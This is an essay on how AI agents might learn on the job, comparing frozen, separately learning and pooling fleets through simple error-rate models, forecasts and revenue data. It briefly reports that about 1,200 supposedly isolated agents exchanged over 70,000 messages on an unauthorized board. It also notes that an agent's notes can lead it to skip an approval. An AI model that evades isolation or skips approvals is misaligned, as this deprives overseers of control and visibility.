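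Safety tests before release can also miss problems in agents whose models are frozen. Developers test the model without the notes that an agent will have accumulated after six months at a firm, and those notes can lead it to skip an approval just as new weights can. But a supervisor can read the notes and delete the line that caused the mistake, while nobody can yet read weights that way.

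## How agents that outperform humans would differ on the two routes

A fault in a frozen model's weights affects every copy, while a misleading note that an agent writes on the job may affect only that agent. If a bookkeeping agent finds a better way to reconcile accounts, the improvement may likewise stay with that agent, as it would with most human workers, or the developer may be able to give it to the other agents. Agents could therefore outperform people in different ways, depending on whether they learn on the job and whether what they learn is shared.

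On the trained-once route, the developer runs many identical experts, which improve only when a new model replaces the old one. On the learning-on-the-job route, the agents may start out alike and diverge as they learn, or they may learn separately and pool what they learn. The table shows roughly what to expect from each route.

| | Identical experts | Separate learners | Pooling fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
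| Probably beats people first at | common work that is easy to check, such as coding | long service with one firm or client | common jobs full of rare problems, such as driving |
| Stays weak at | unwritten local knowledge | anything one agent seldom meets | work that few customers have or that they keep private |
| A new skill reaches every agent | with the next release, often after months | only through teaching or copying | at the next merge, perhaps within hours |
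| A learned mistake affects | every instance | one agent and any copies of it | every instance after the merge |

### Experts who can't form memories

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and people would still call her intelligent. Drexler's point is that "intelligent" can mean quick to learn, like a child, or already competent, like an expert. Learning ability and competence are hard to separate in people, but developers separate them whenever they freeze a model.

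A fleet of such experts should beat people first at work where most of the skill is general. The experts would also be easy to hire. Patel points out that employers have trouble telling good candidates from bad ones and that a bad hire is expensive. But a firm that is happy with one instance of a model can start another.

The drawback of copying is that no agent is much better than the others. Among a thousand human analysts, a few are outstanding, and Patel argues that such people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. AI models at any one time are all about equally capable. He concludes that comparing a model with the median worker overestimates the model's value, but that the effect of models could be explosive once they match the best people, because every instance would then be that capable.

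Even many copies of an outstanding agent would have trouble with work that needs many different ideas. In a November 2025 conversation, Patel asked Sutskever what a research company would gain from copies of Sutskever. He expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently". Using several companies' models may not help much either, because the models are so alike. Sutskever thinks this is because their developers pre-train them on the same data, and that differences only begin to appear in later training. He suggests competition as one remedy, since an agent that can see what the others are trying has a reason to try something else.

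Copies of the same agent also make the same mistakes. If the model misreads a box on a new tax form, a thousand firms using it will file returns with the same error. A thousand human bookkeepers would make different mistakes, so a tax inspector could spot the unusual returns by comparing them. However, one correction from the developer fixes the copied agent's mistake for every firm.

### Copies that grow apart

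In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) describes workers who are identical when copied and then diverge as they learn from different experiences. These workers are "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that are detailed enough to behave like the original person. Hanson assumed that people might build uploads before understanding intelligence well enough to design it.

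An uploaded copy of a contract lawyer can start work immediately, because it doesn't need a childhood or a law degree. In Hanson's example, the lawyer agrees to more copies as long as each can earn enough for a life worth living, even if it has to borrow the money for its own hardware. Wages for contract lawyers fall to near the lowest that any uploaded contract lawyer will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers end up as copies of her. Hanson expected big families of copies to do worse in creative trades because they think too much alike. He thought standardised workers might have an advantage in contract law, especially in building a reputation.

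Hanson's workers learn as well as people only because they are uploaded people. Language models aren't uploads, but his economics would apply to any agent that can learn a job and then be copied. Such an agent would probably first outperform people in long assignments. After two years at a firm, it would know the firm as well as a long-serving employee does, and the firm could copy it instead of training a second one.

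Thinking faster would have a limited effect on how quickly an agent learns a job. Hanson notes that a fast upload could quickly master the books of a trade, but that people learn most of what they know in most jobs by watching and working with colleagues. A bookkeeping agent that thinks a hundred times faster than its supervisor still has to wait for her to answer its questions, and for the month to end before it can do the month-end accounts.

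Separate learning is also wasteful. Drexler observes that if every agent learns alone, costs and benefits grow in proportion to the number of agents, but each agent takes just as long to learn. If a thousand bookkeeping agents learn this way, each one has to be fooled by the same invoice scam before it learns to spot it. The advantage is that an agent that draws the wrong conclusion doesn't pass it on, unless somebody copies that agent.

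Hanson also suggested that uploads might wear out, going mad or becoming less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. It would then make sense to invest only in backups from before that point. Neural networks that lose plasticity have a similar problem. A firm could go back to an earlier copy of its agent, but it would lose whatever the agent had learned since.

### Sutskever's student and Patel's hive mind

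Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" have led people to expect a finished system that can do everything. By that standard, he says, humans aren't AGIs either, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He told Patel that he might instead produce a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an excellent and eager student who knows very little. It would go out to become a programmer or a doctor, and would learn partly by trial and error during deployment. Sutskever agreed when Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that can already do every job.

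In Drexler's terms, Sutskever defines superintelligence by the child's kind of intelligence, which is the ability to learn. His student would start out worse than a fleet of trained experts at nearly every job, and to overtake them later it would need a way to judge its own work. Sutskever compares this to a teenager learning to drive, who can immediately sense how badly she is doing. He calls this sense a value function and considers it extremely robust in people. He has opinions about how to build something similar but wouldn't discuss them, and he says nobody yet knows how to build the system he has in mind.

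The idea of merging what the students learn came from Patel. Instances of one model would take different jobs throughout the economy, learn them at the same time and then combine what they learned. The model could then do every job, and Patel would consider it functionally superintelligent even if nobody had used it to improve AI software. When he asked whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion, Sutskever answered only that very rapid economic growth was possible. Sutskever found the speed of that growth hard to predict because the workers would be very efficient, but the world is big and its parts move at different speeds.

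Patel had already made this argument in his early 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, where he says that people overlook the collective advantages of digital workers, which can be merged as well as copied. In December 2025, he added a mechanism that the researcher Beren Millidge had suggested to him. Agents learn on the job and send what they have learned to a central "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches by distillation. Each agent could be quite specialised, with a general reasoning core plus the knowledge and skills for its own job.

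A model that does a thousand jobs as well as an experienced person would be more capable than any individual, but it might still be worse at surgery than the best surgeon. To beat her, it would have to gain more from many surgeons' experience than one surgeon can gain from her own, or learn something useful for surgery from the other 999 jobs. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives a reason to expect some learning to carry over between jobs. He thinks that people compress what they learn and that this helps them generalise. That seems plausible for related jobs such as bookkeeping and auditing, but a model would probably learn much less about surgery from litigation.

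### Pooling in Drexler's services

In his report, Drexler argues that AI will develop as a wide range of services, such as translation or engineering design, and that nobody needs a single agent that can do everything. Like the identical experts, the agents providing these services don't do the learning themselves, but they still pool their experience through a separate development service. That service collects data from many instances, uses it to produce an upgraded version, tests that version and releases it. Drexler thinks this will usually work better than letting each system modify itself.

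His example is self-driving cars. When he wrote, Tesla was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and all of them could contribute experience. He says a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete in performance or safety.

Drexler claims that a fleet of $N$ agents with similar tasks collects a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time. He also claims that if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular agent will encounter that error is at most $1/N$. In a fleet of a thousand bookkeeping agents, each at a different firm, a prompt correction after one firm falls for an invoice scam protects the other 999. Advising a single agent every time it meets an unfamiliar situation might be an intolerable burden for human supervisors, but the burden is small when each answer helps the whole fleet.

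The second claim depends on errors appearing one at a time. The misread tax form is an exception, because all thousand agents encounter it on the same morning, before anyone can correct the first mistake.

Drexler would use much the same machinery as Millidge's hive mind, but more narrowly. He sees no compelling advantage in training one system on radically different tasks and would rather build broad abilities from components that each learn one thing well. Driving experience would improve the driving service but not the legal service. The agents would also stay fixed between upgrades, so developers could test each version. Cursor's updates to Composer, made every five hours, are closer to this than to Sutskever's student. If Drexler's agents were upgraded every six months, they would be hard to distinguish from identical experts.

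Agents with fixed weights can also pool their findings by sending messages. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated did this in July 2026, when, according to METR, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board.

### A thousand days of experience in one day

A simple model shows how much pooling might be worth. Suppose a worker's error rate after $n$ days of experience, relative to the first day, is

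$$e(n) = n^{-0.3}$$

The assumed exponent is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for the effect of more data on text prediction, but error rates on jobs may well follow a different curve. With the assumed exponent, ten times as much experience halves the error rate.

Suppose a thousand instances each work for a day and then pool everything they have learned. The next morning, each has the benefit of a thousand days' experience, which would take one person four years at 250 working days a year.

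| Total experience (days) | Time for one worker | Time for a pooling fleet of 1,000 | Relative error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 weeks | – | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 4 years | 1 day | 0.126 |
| 10,000 | 40 years | 2 weeks | 0.063 |
| 250,000 | 1,000 years | 1 year | 0.024 |

The first day of pooling cuts the error rate by a factor of $1000^{0.3} \approx 7.9$. After two weeks, the fleet has as much experience as a person gets in a career. An equally able agent that learns separately makes 7.9 times as many errors as the pooling fleet, however long both have been working.

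The result depends heavily on the exponent. A thousandfold increase in experience would only halve the error rate if the exponent were 0.1, but would cut it by a factor of 32 if the exponent were 0.5.

The model also treats all days as interchangeable. A thousand agents on their first day have a thousand experiences of the same day, and none of them has closed a month's accounts or found out what the auditors thought of a decision it made a year earlier. Pooling can't speed up lessons that depend on waiting for results, so in any job where such lessons matter, the fleet learns less on its first day than a person does in four years.

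#### When the experiences overlap

Agents that do similar work will often learn the same thing. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information $N$ observations contain when any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand days of pooled experience count as 91, and the error rate falls by a factor of 3.9. At that correlation, a day of the whole fleet's experience can't count as more than $1/\rho$, or 100 days, however large the fleet becomes. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand days count as about ten, and the error rate only halves.

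A fleet of agents encounters rare events much sooner than a single agent does, even if much of its work is processing the same routine invoices. If a bookkeeper encounters a certain kind of fraud once in a thousand working days on average, that is about once every four years. In a fleet of a thousand bookkeepers, there is a 63% chance that at least one will encounter it on any given day.

#### When customers won't share

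If the thousand agents work for 50 firms, with 20 agents at each, and the firms don't share experience with each other, each agent gains from 20 days of experience instead of a thousand. The error rate then falls by a factor of $20^{0.3} \approx 2.5$.

In practice, a developer could probably share some lessons but not others. Say that half the errors on the first day come from weak general bookkeeping, which all the agents can improve together, and half from not knowing the firm. The remaining error rate is then

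$$\frac{0.5}{1000^{0.3}} + \frac{0.5}{20^{0.3}} \approx 0.063 + 0.204 = 0.267$$

which is an improvement by a factor of 3.8. About three quarters of the remaining errors are now local. At a firm with a single agent, pooling with other firms could never do better than halve the errors of the first day, no matter how many other firms took part.

#### When lessons can't be merged

If the agents can't combine what they have learned, each needs a thousand days to reach the level the pooling fleet reaches in one. Even an imperfect merge helps, though. If 90% of the lessons are lost, the fleet still has the equivalent of a hundred days of experience, and the error rate falls by a factor of 4.0; if 99% are lost, the error rate still halves.

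This assumes that the lost lessons simply disappear. A merge that damages existing skills could leave the whole fleet worse than before, and it would also give every instance any mistakes that some had learned.

Instead of merging weights, a developer can collect the agents' records and train one model on them, as Drexler proposes, but customers have to hand over those records. Merging weights is therefore most valuable where records are private. A firm that won't release its accounts might agree to release the weights of an agent that has learned from them, if nobody could extract the accounts from the weights.

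### A jump followed by a slow climb

In this model, pooling causes both a sudden rise in ability and diminishing returns. The fleet's error rate falls by a factor of eight on the first day, but takes a thousand days to fall by another factor of eight.

Patel similarly expects each of the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal on the job and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if learning followed a power law in the number of instances, which is the form used in the model. In that model, the first thousand agents lower the error rate from 1 to 0.126 in a day, and a second thousand would lower it only to 0.102.

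The size of the jump also depends on how much the model already knows. If training before release was worth $k$ days of experience, the first day of pooling cuts the error rate by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{k + N}{k}\right)^{0.3}$$

For a fleet of a thousand, this is 4.0 if training was worth ten days, but only 1.2 if it was worth a thousand days. Widely shared skills such as coding get most of the advance training, so they should improve least suddenly. The largest jumps should come in jobs that nobody has built training environments for, if many instances do those jobs and can share what they learn.

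A steady fall in errors can look like a sudden improvement to a customer. Suppose a job consists of 100 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An agent that gets 1% of the steps wrong completes the job 37% of the time. If its error rate falls by a factor of 7.9, it succeeds 88% of the time, and the customer may no longer need a person to redo the work. Cutting the error rate by the same factor again raises the success rate to 98%, which is a smaller gain for most purposes but could matter a great deal in surgery.

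Pooling might also arrive gradually. Patel compares continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed could be very powerful but which developers are still improving. He expects a company to release something that counts as progress on continual learning, followed by many more years of work. If the model is right, this would soften the jump. If the first version of merging keeps 1% of what a thousand agents learn, a later version keeps 10%, and a third keeps everything, each version halves the error rate.

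Patel's hive mind would therefore probably not appear overnight, but its agents would improve at many jobs at once. If Epoch AI's central estimate of seven million digital workers were spread evenly over a thousand occupations, each occupation would have 7,000 instances, enough to cut errors by a factor of 14 in a day at a job the model had never practised. The effect on the economy could be sudden even if progress in each job slowed soon afterwards.

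### Would the most widely deployed developer pull ahead?

A developer with more agents at work collects more experience, which makes its agents better and attracts more customers. If this cycle is strong enough, one company could end up with most of the market. Patel agrees that a company that suddenly and fully solved continual learning would win the competition. He expects instead that a company would release a partial solution, and that rivals would work out how it was done by using it and soon have a slightly better version. He adds that earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chatbot users, have done very little to reduce competition.

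However, copying a method doesn't copy the experience collected with it. Suppose a rival starts pooling experience a thousand days after the leader, with a fleet of the same size. After its first day, the rival makes about eight times as many errors as the leader. After 100 days it makes twice as many, and after a thousand days 1.2 times as many. So the rival can nearly catch up, but it has to find as many customers as the leader while its agents are clearly worse.

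A permanent lead in deployment is worth less than it sounds, because a developer with ten times as many agents on a job as a rival has only half the rival's error rate. Many firms would accept twice as many errors in sorting invoices if the price were low enough, but few clients would accept that in a lawsuit, where a slightly better argument can decide the case.

When Patel pressed him on this point, Sutskever said he expects rivals to produce something similar to any advance and push prices down, as they have so far. He also thinks competition will lead companies to specialise, so that one company's AI is much better at litigation and another's at some other complicated business. Each would have needed a lot of compute and experience to reach that level, and the others wouldn't want to learn the same thing from scratch. Patel replied that this requires several companies to have such learners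 at about the same time. If one company had one first, it could put an instance in every job. Sutskever called that a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would go differently.

The model gives his intuition some support, because errors depend on experience with the particular skill. Suppose the biggest developer has ten times as many agents as a specialist overall, but only a tenth as many in litigation. It then makes twice as many errors in litigation as the specialist. It can't easily close this gap by spending money, since its agents learn litigation only if clients trust them with lawsuits. But if the big developer enters litigation first, as in Patel's scenario, there is no specialist already holding the niche.

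Owning many identical workers might also give a developer power over prices. Hanson expected each family of copied uploads to price its work like software, charging well above the cost of running one more copy to recover the cost of training. He thought some families would centralise the decision about how many copies to make so that they could control prices. An AI developer already makes that decision centrally, but rival developers with similar agents would limit what it could charge.

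If customers refuse to share their experience, a supplier's size matters less, but changing suppliers becomes harder. After a year, a bookkeeping firm's 20 agents have 5,000 days of experience with its habits, and their local error rate is 7.8% of its first-day level. A rival's agent would start with about 13 times as many local errors. The firm might stay with its supplier even if another company's model were much better at bookkeeping in general. It could switch more easily if the lessons were in notes that it could give to the new agents on their first day.

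## Forecasts that depend on learning on the job

An agent's experience can tie a customer to the agent's supplier only once agents can learn a lot in a year on the job. Forecasts of when they will be able to do so range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. Forecasts of when agents will outperform people vary even more, because some forecasters don't think this requires learning on the job.

A short formula shows how the two judgments combine. Let $a$ be the probability that agents have everything else they need by some date. Let $r$ be the probability that they also need human-like learning on the job, and $q$ the probability that developers have achieved it by then, given that everything else is in place. The probability that agents outperform people by that date is

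$$P = a\,\big(1 - r\,(1 - q)\big)$$

Suppose $a$ is 50%. A forecaster who thinks learning is almost certainly necessary ($r = 0.9$) and unlikely to arrive in time ($q = 0.1$) gets about 10%. If she becomes confident that it will arrive in time ($q = 0.9$), she gets 46%. Another forecaster who thinks learning is almost certainly unnecessary ($r = 0.1$) also gets 46%, even if he thinks it is unlikely to arrive in time ($q = 0.1$). An early date alone therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster expects learning to arrive in time or thinks it is unnecessary.

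### Necessary and years away

In June 2025, Patel said he would take an even bet that by 2028 AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He would also take an even bet that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. An AI video editor, for example, would understand his preferences and audience after six months as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to current models, but he pointed out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

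In December 2025, Patel made a similar forecast. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years, until roughly 2031 to 2036. He expected AGI, which he defined as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two.

Patel sounds more impatient in his 2026 essays. In June, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he sketched how learning might work at the end of 2027. An agent works alongside a user for a week, the user gives it a thumbs up, and the base model distils what the agent learned into its weights. He gave this scenario no probability, and it describes an early version, so it doesn't replace the 2032 bet. In August, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still called such learning necessary and wrote about it as yet to come.

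In December he had expected rivals to catch up quickly with any breakthrough, but by August he thought that learning from deployment would increase the advantage of being ahead and lead companies to release their best models sooner. Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for four months before the public release. If the model had been able to learn from deployment, that delay would have meant four months less experience.

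Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that agents able to work like employees or interns were about a decade away. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, he based this on 15 years of watching predictions in the field and gave no probability. He saw the lack of lasting learning as one of several deficits and expected all of them to need progress, so solving continual learning would bring his date forward less than Patel's. Mowshowitz called a decade "an eternity" and objected that Karpathy assumed a steady rate of progress even though AI was already speeding up AI research.

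Transformer reports that Karpathy has also said the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. That may be less than a decade, depending on how long each paper takes.

### Necessary but close

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that they had only one serious disagreement. He gave flexible learning on the job a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, while Patel gave it the same chance by 2032. Kokotajlo expected a superhuman coder in early 2028, at about the same time as Patel's tax agent. He thought AI would then speed up AI research so much that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would come later in 2028.

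Kokotajlo's date is early because he doesn't think a superhuman coder needs this kind of learning, though he may agree with Patel that most other jobs do. Learning also arrives gradually in his scenario. Developers fine-tune a model on new data every week and eventually every day, and the data includes more and more records of real work. Cursor already updates its coding agent more often than that.

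Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the boldest date. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, he said on the podcast *No Priors* that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

### Not necessary for the capability in question

In August 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, he said there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two, but that developers might not have to. He said broad training plus learning within a long context "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He was 90% confident of reaching that within ten years, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three.

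Patel asked when he would be equally happy with a human or an AI editor after each had worked for him for six months. Amodei again guessed one to three years. He said the AI would catch up by reading old interviews, viewers' comments and the history of past edits, and by questioning the staff. He added that users of Claude Code seldom complained that it lacked a year's experience at their company.

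Patel objected that programming is a special case because the codebase acts as external memory. Amodei answered that, if so, the model gets from its context what a new programmer takes six months to learn. He is right if the codebase contains everything the programmer would learn, but the disagreement then shifts to jobs where nobody has written down most of what a worker learns.

Ryan Greenblatt's median for things "going crazy" was roughly 2032, the same year as Patel's bet on learning. He expected developers to compensate for poor sample efficiency with more data, compute and practice environments, and to fully automate AI research before AI matched the best people at learning on the job. He estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while training runs would soon use $10^{27}$, about 3,300 times as much. A model that learned as efficiently as a person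 from both data and compute would therefore far surpass human level almost immediately.

Greenblatt has since become more optimistic about tasks that need little learning on the job. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post for Redwood Research, he expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas, and take a person years or even decades. At 90% reliability, he expected the limit to be tasks that take a person hours or days.

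| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | 50% |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 2032 | 50% |
| Kokotajlo | mid-2025 | Flexible learning on the job | End of 2028 | 50% |
| Greenblatt | June 2025 | Things "going crazy" | About 2032 | 50% |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like employees | About 2035 | None given |
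| Douglas | Late 2025 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 | None given |
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI editor as good as a human one after six months | 2027–2029 | About 50% |
| Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | By 2036 | 90% |

### Did 2026 bring a satisfying solution?

"Satisfying" can be read strictly or loosely. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb what it learned without overwriting old memories. The standard was easier in a small play-money prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* Better learning from context would count, as long as the advance was conceptual, applied to general language models and amounted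 to more than a promising paper. The market stood at 40% in September 2025.

Douglas's prediction looks wrong, though there was some progress. Frozen models that learned nothing from repeated board games in July were gaining two to five objectives by October, and Cursor's frequent updates change the weights of a working agent. But Cursor's engineers still design the reward, collect the feedback and decide what to release, so Composer falls well short of Liu's standard. The model that edited its own weights in November began every session from the original weights. The result an employer would find satisfying is surely an agent that learns a job over six months, as Patel's editors do, and no publicly known agent had come close to that by late November 2026.

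Cursor's updates fit Patel's own forecast for 2026 better in substance than in wording. They count as progress towards continual learning, but the company calls them "real-time RL".

Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken had also expected that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an agent to do their taxes. Amodei said in February that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had climbed from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. But in June Patel still listed filing taxes among the computer tasks where progress was strangely slow, so his forecast of 2028 looks more realistic.

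### What revenue can test

In June 2025, Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He was answering Bricken, who thought that even with stalled progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Six months later, Patel argued that models couldn't yet replace knowledge workers, because firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for models that could, and they were paying far less. He expected AI revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, with much knowledge work still not automated.

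Revenue has grown faster than that forecast seemed to require. Amodei said that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9–10 billion over 2025. In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and in September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's near $70 billion. If both figures are right, the companies' combined annualised revenue was about $135 billion, which is still less than 0.3% of the $50 trillion that Patel gives for the world's annual wages.

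None of this tests the 25% estimate, which assumed that progress stopped in June 2025, because companies have kept releasing better models and customers are paying for those. Revenue also doesn't measure job losses. A programmer who spends $1,000 a month on an agent adds to Anthropic's revenue even if she keeps her job. Much of the demand comes from programming, where agents can read most of what they need to know.

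Data on adoption are just as ambiguous. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Two explanations fit these figures. Patel would say that the agents lack skills people gain on the job. He dismisses slow diffusion as an explanation, calling it "cope", because agents should be easier to take on than new employees, who can't read a company's entire message history in minutes. Amodei thinks slow diffusion is a real cause of delay, because a large company has to get an agent past its lawyers and security staff, then explain to managers how 3,000 developers will use it.

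### Why AI research is the critical case

If frozen models can automate AI research, Patel's forecast date could be wrong even if he is right about nearly every other job, because the automated researchers could invent the learning methods that agents need for those jobs.

AI research also seems to suit frozen models. Much of it is writing code and running experiments with measurable results. It still involves local knowledge, such as why last month's training run failed, but the developer is its own customer. It owns the records, can train on them without asking permission, and can use what the model learns across thousands of instances. The obstacles to training a model on one small firm's filing habits hardly apply.

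The best evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In February, Amodei had put the speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%, but he was estimating productivity, not the growth of benchmark scores.

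The result surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Mowshowitz writes that the report moved many people towards earlier dates, and that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

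The acceleration is clear only when METR includes unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's statement that it saw no significant ones. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but such reports can be badly wrong. In his interview with Amodei, Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done.

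Even if the staff are right, the two figures suggest that AI was helping with only part of the work. If a share $f$ of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/12}$$

which equals 1.9 when $f$ is about 52%. Making AI infinitely fast at that half would raise the total only to 2.1. This is a rough illustration, since research speed and benchmark progress aren't the same thing, but further acceleration would have to come mostly from AI taking over the other half.

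There is early evidence that AI can help with learning methods. The Rio Times describes work by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from such a small edit probably means that the edit brought out an ability the model already had. In a separate experiment where a model edited itself, the three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Neither experiment produced anything close to a method for learning a job.

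METR's findings don't refute Patel's objection that models which learn badly are unlikely to invent a better way to learn, because human researchers at Anthropic remain in control. They can remember from one project to the next which ideas failed and why, so the research process already includes workers who learn on the job. Anthropic also finished training three new internal models between July and October, so it could often replace frozen models instead of teaching them. Frozen models have evidently made researchers much faster, but nobody has yet shown that these models can keep a research programme going for months without people who learn from the work.
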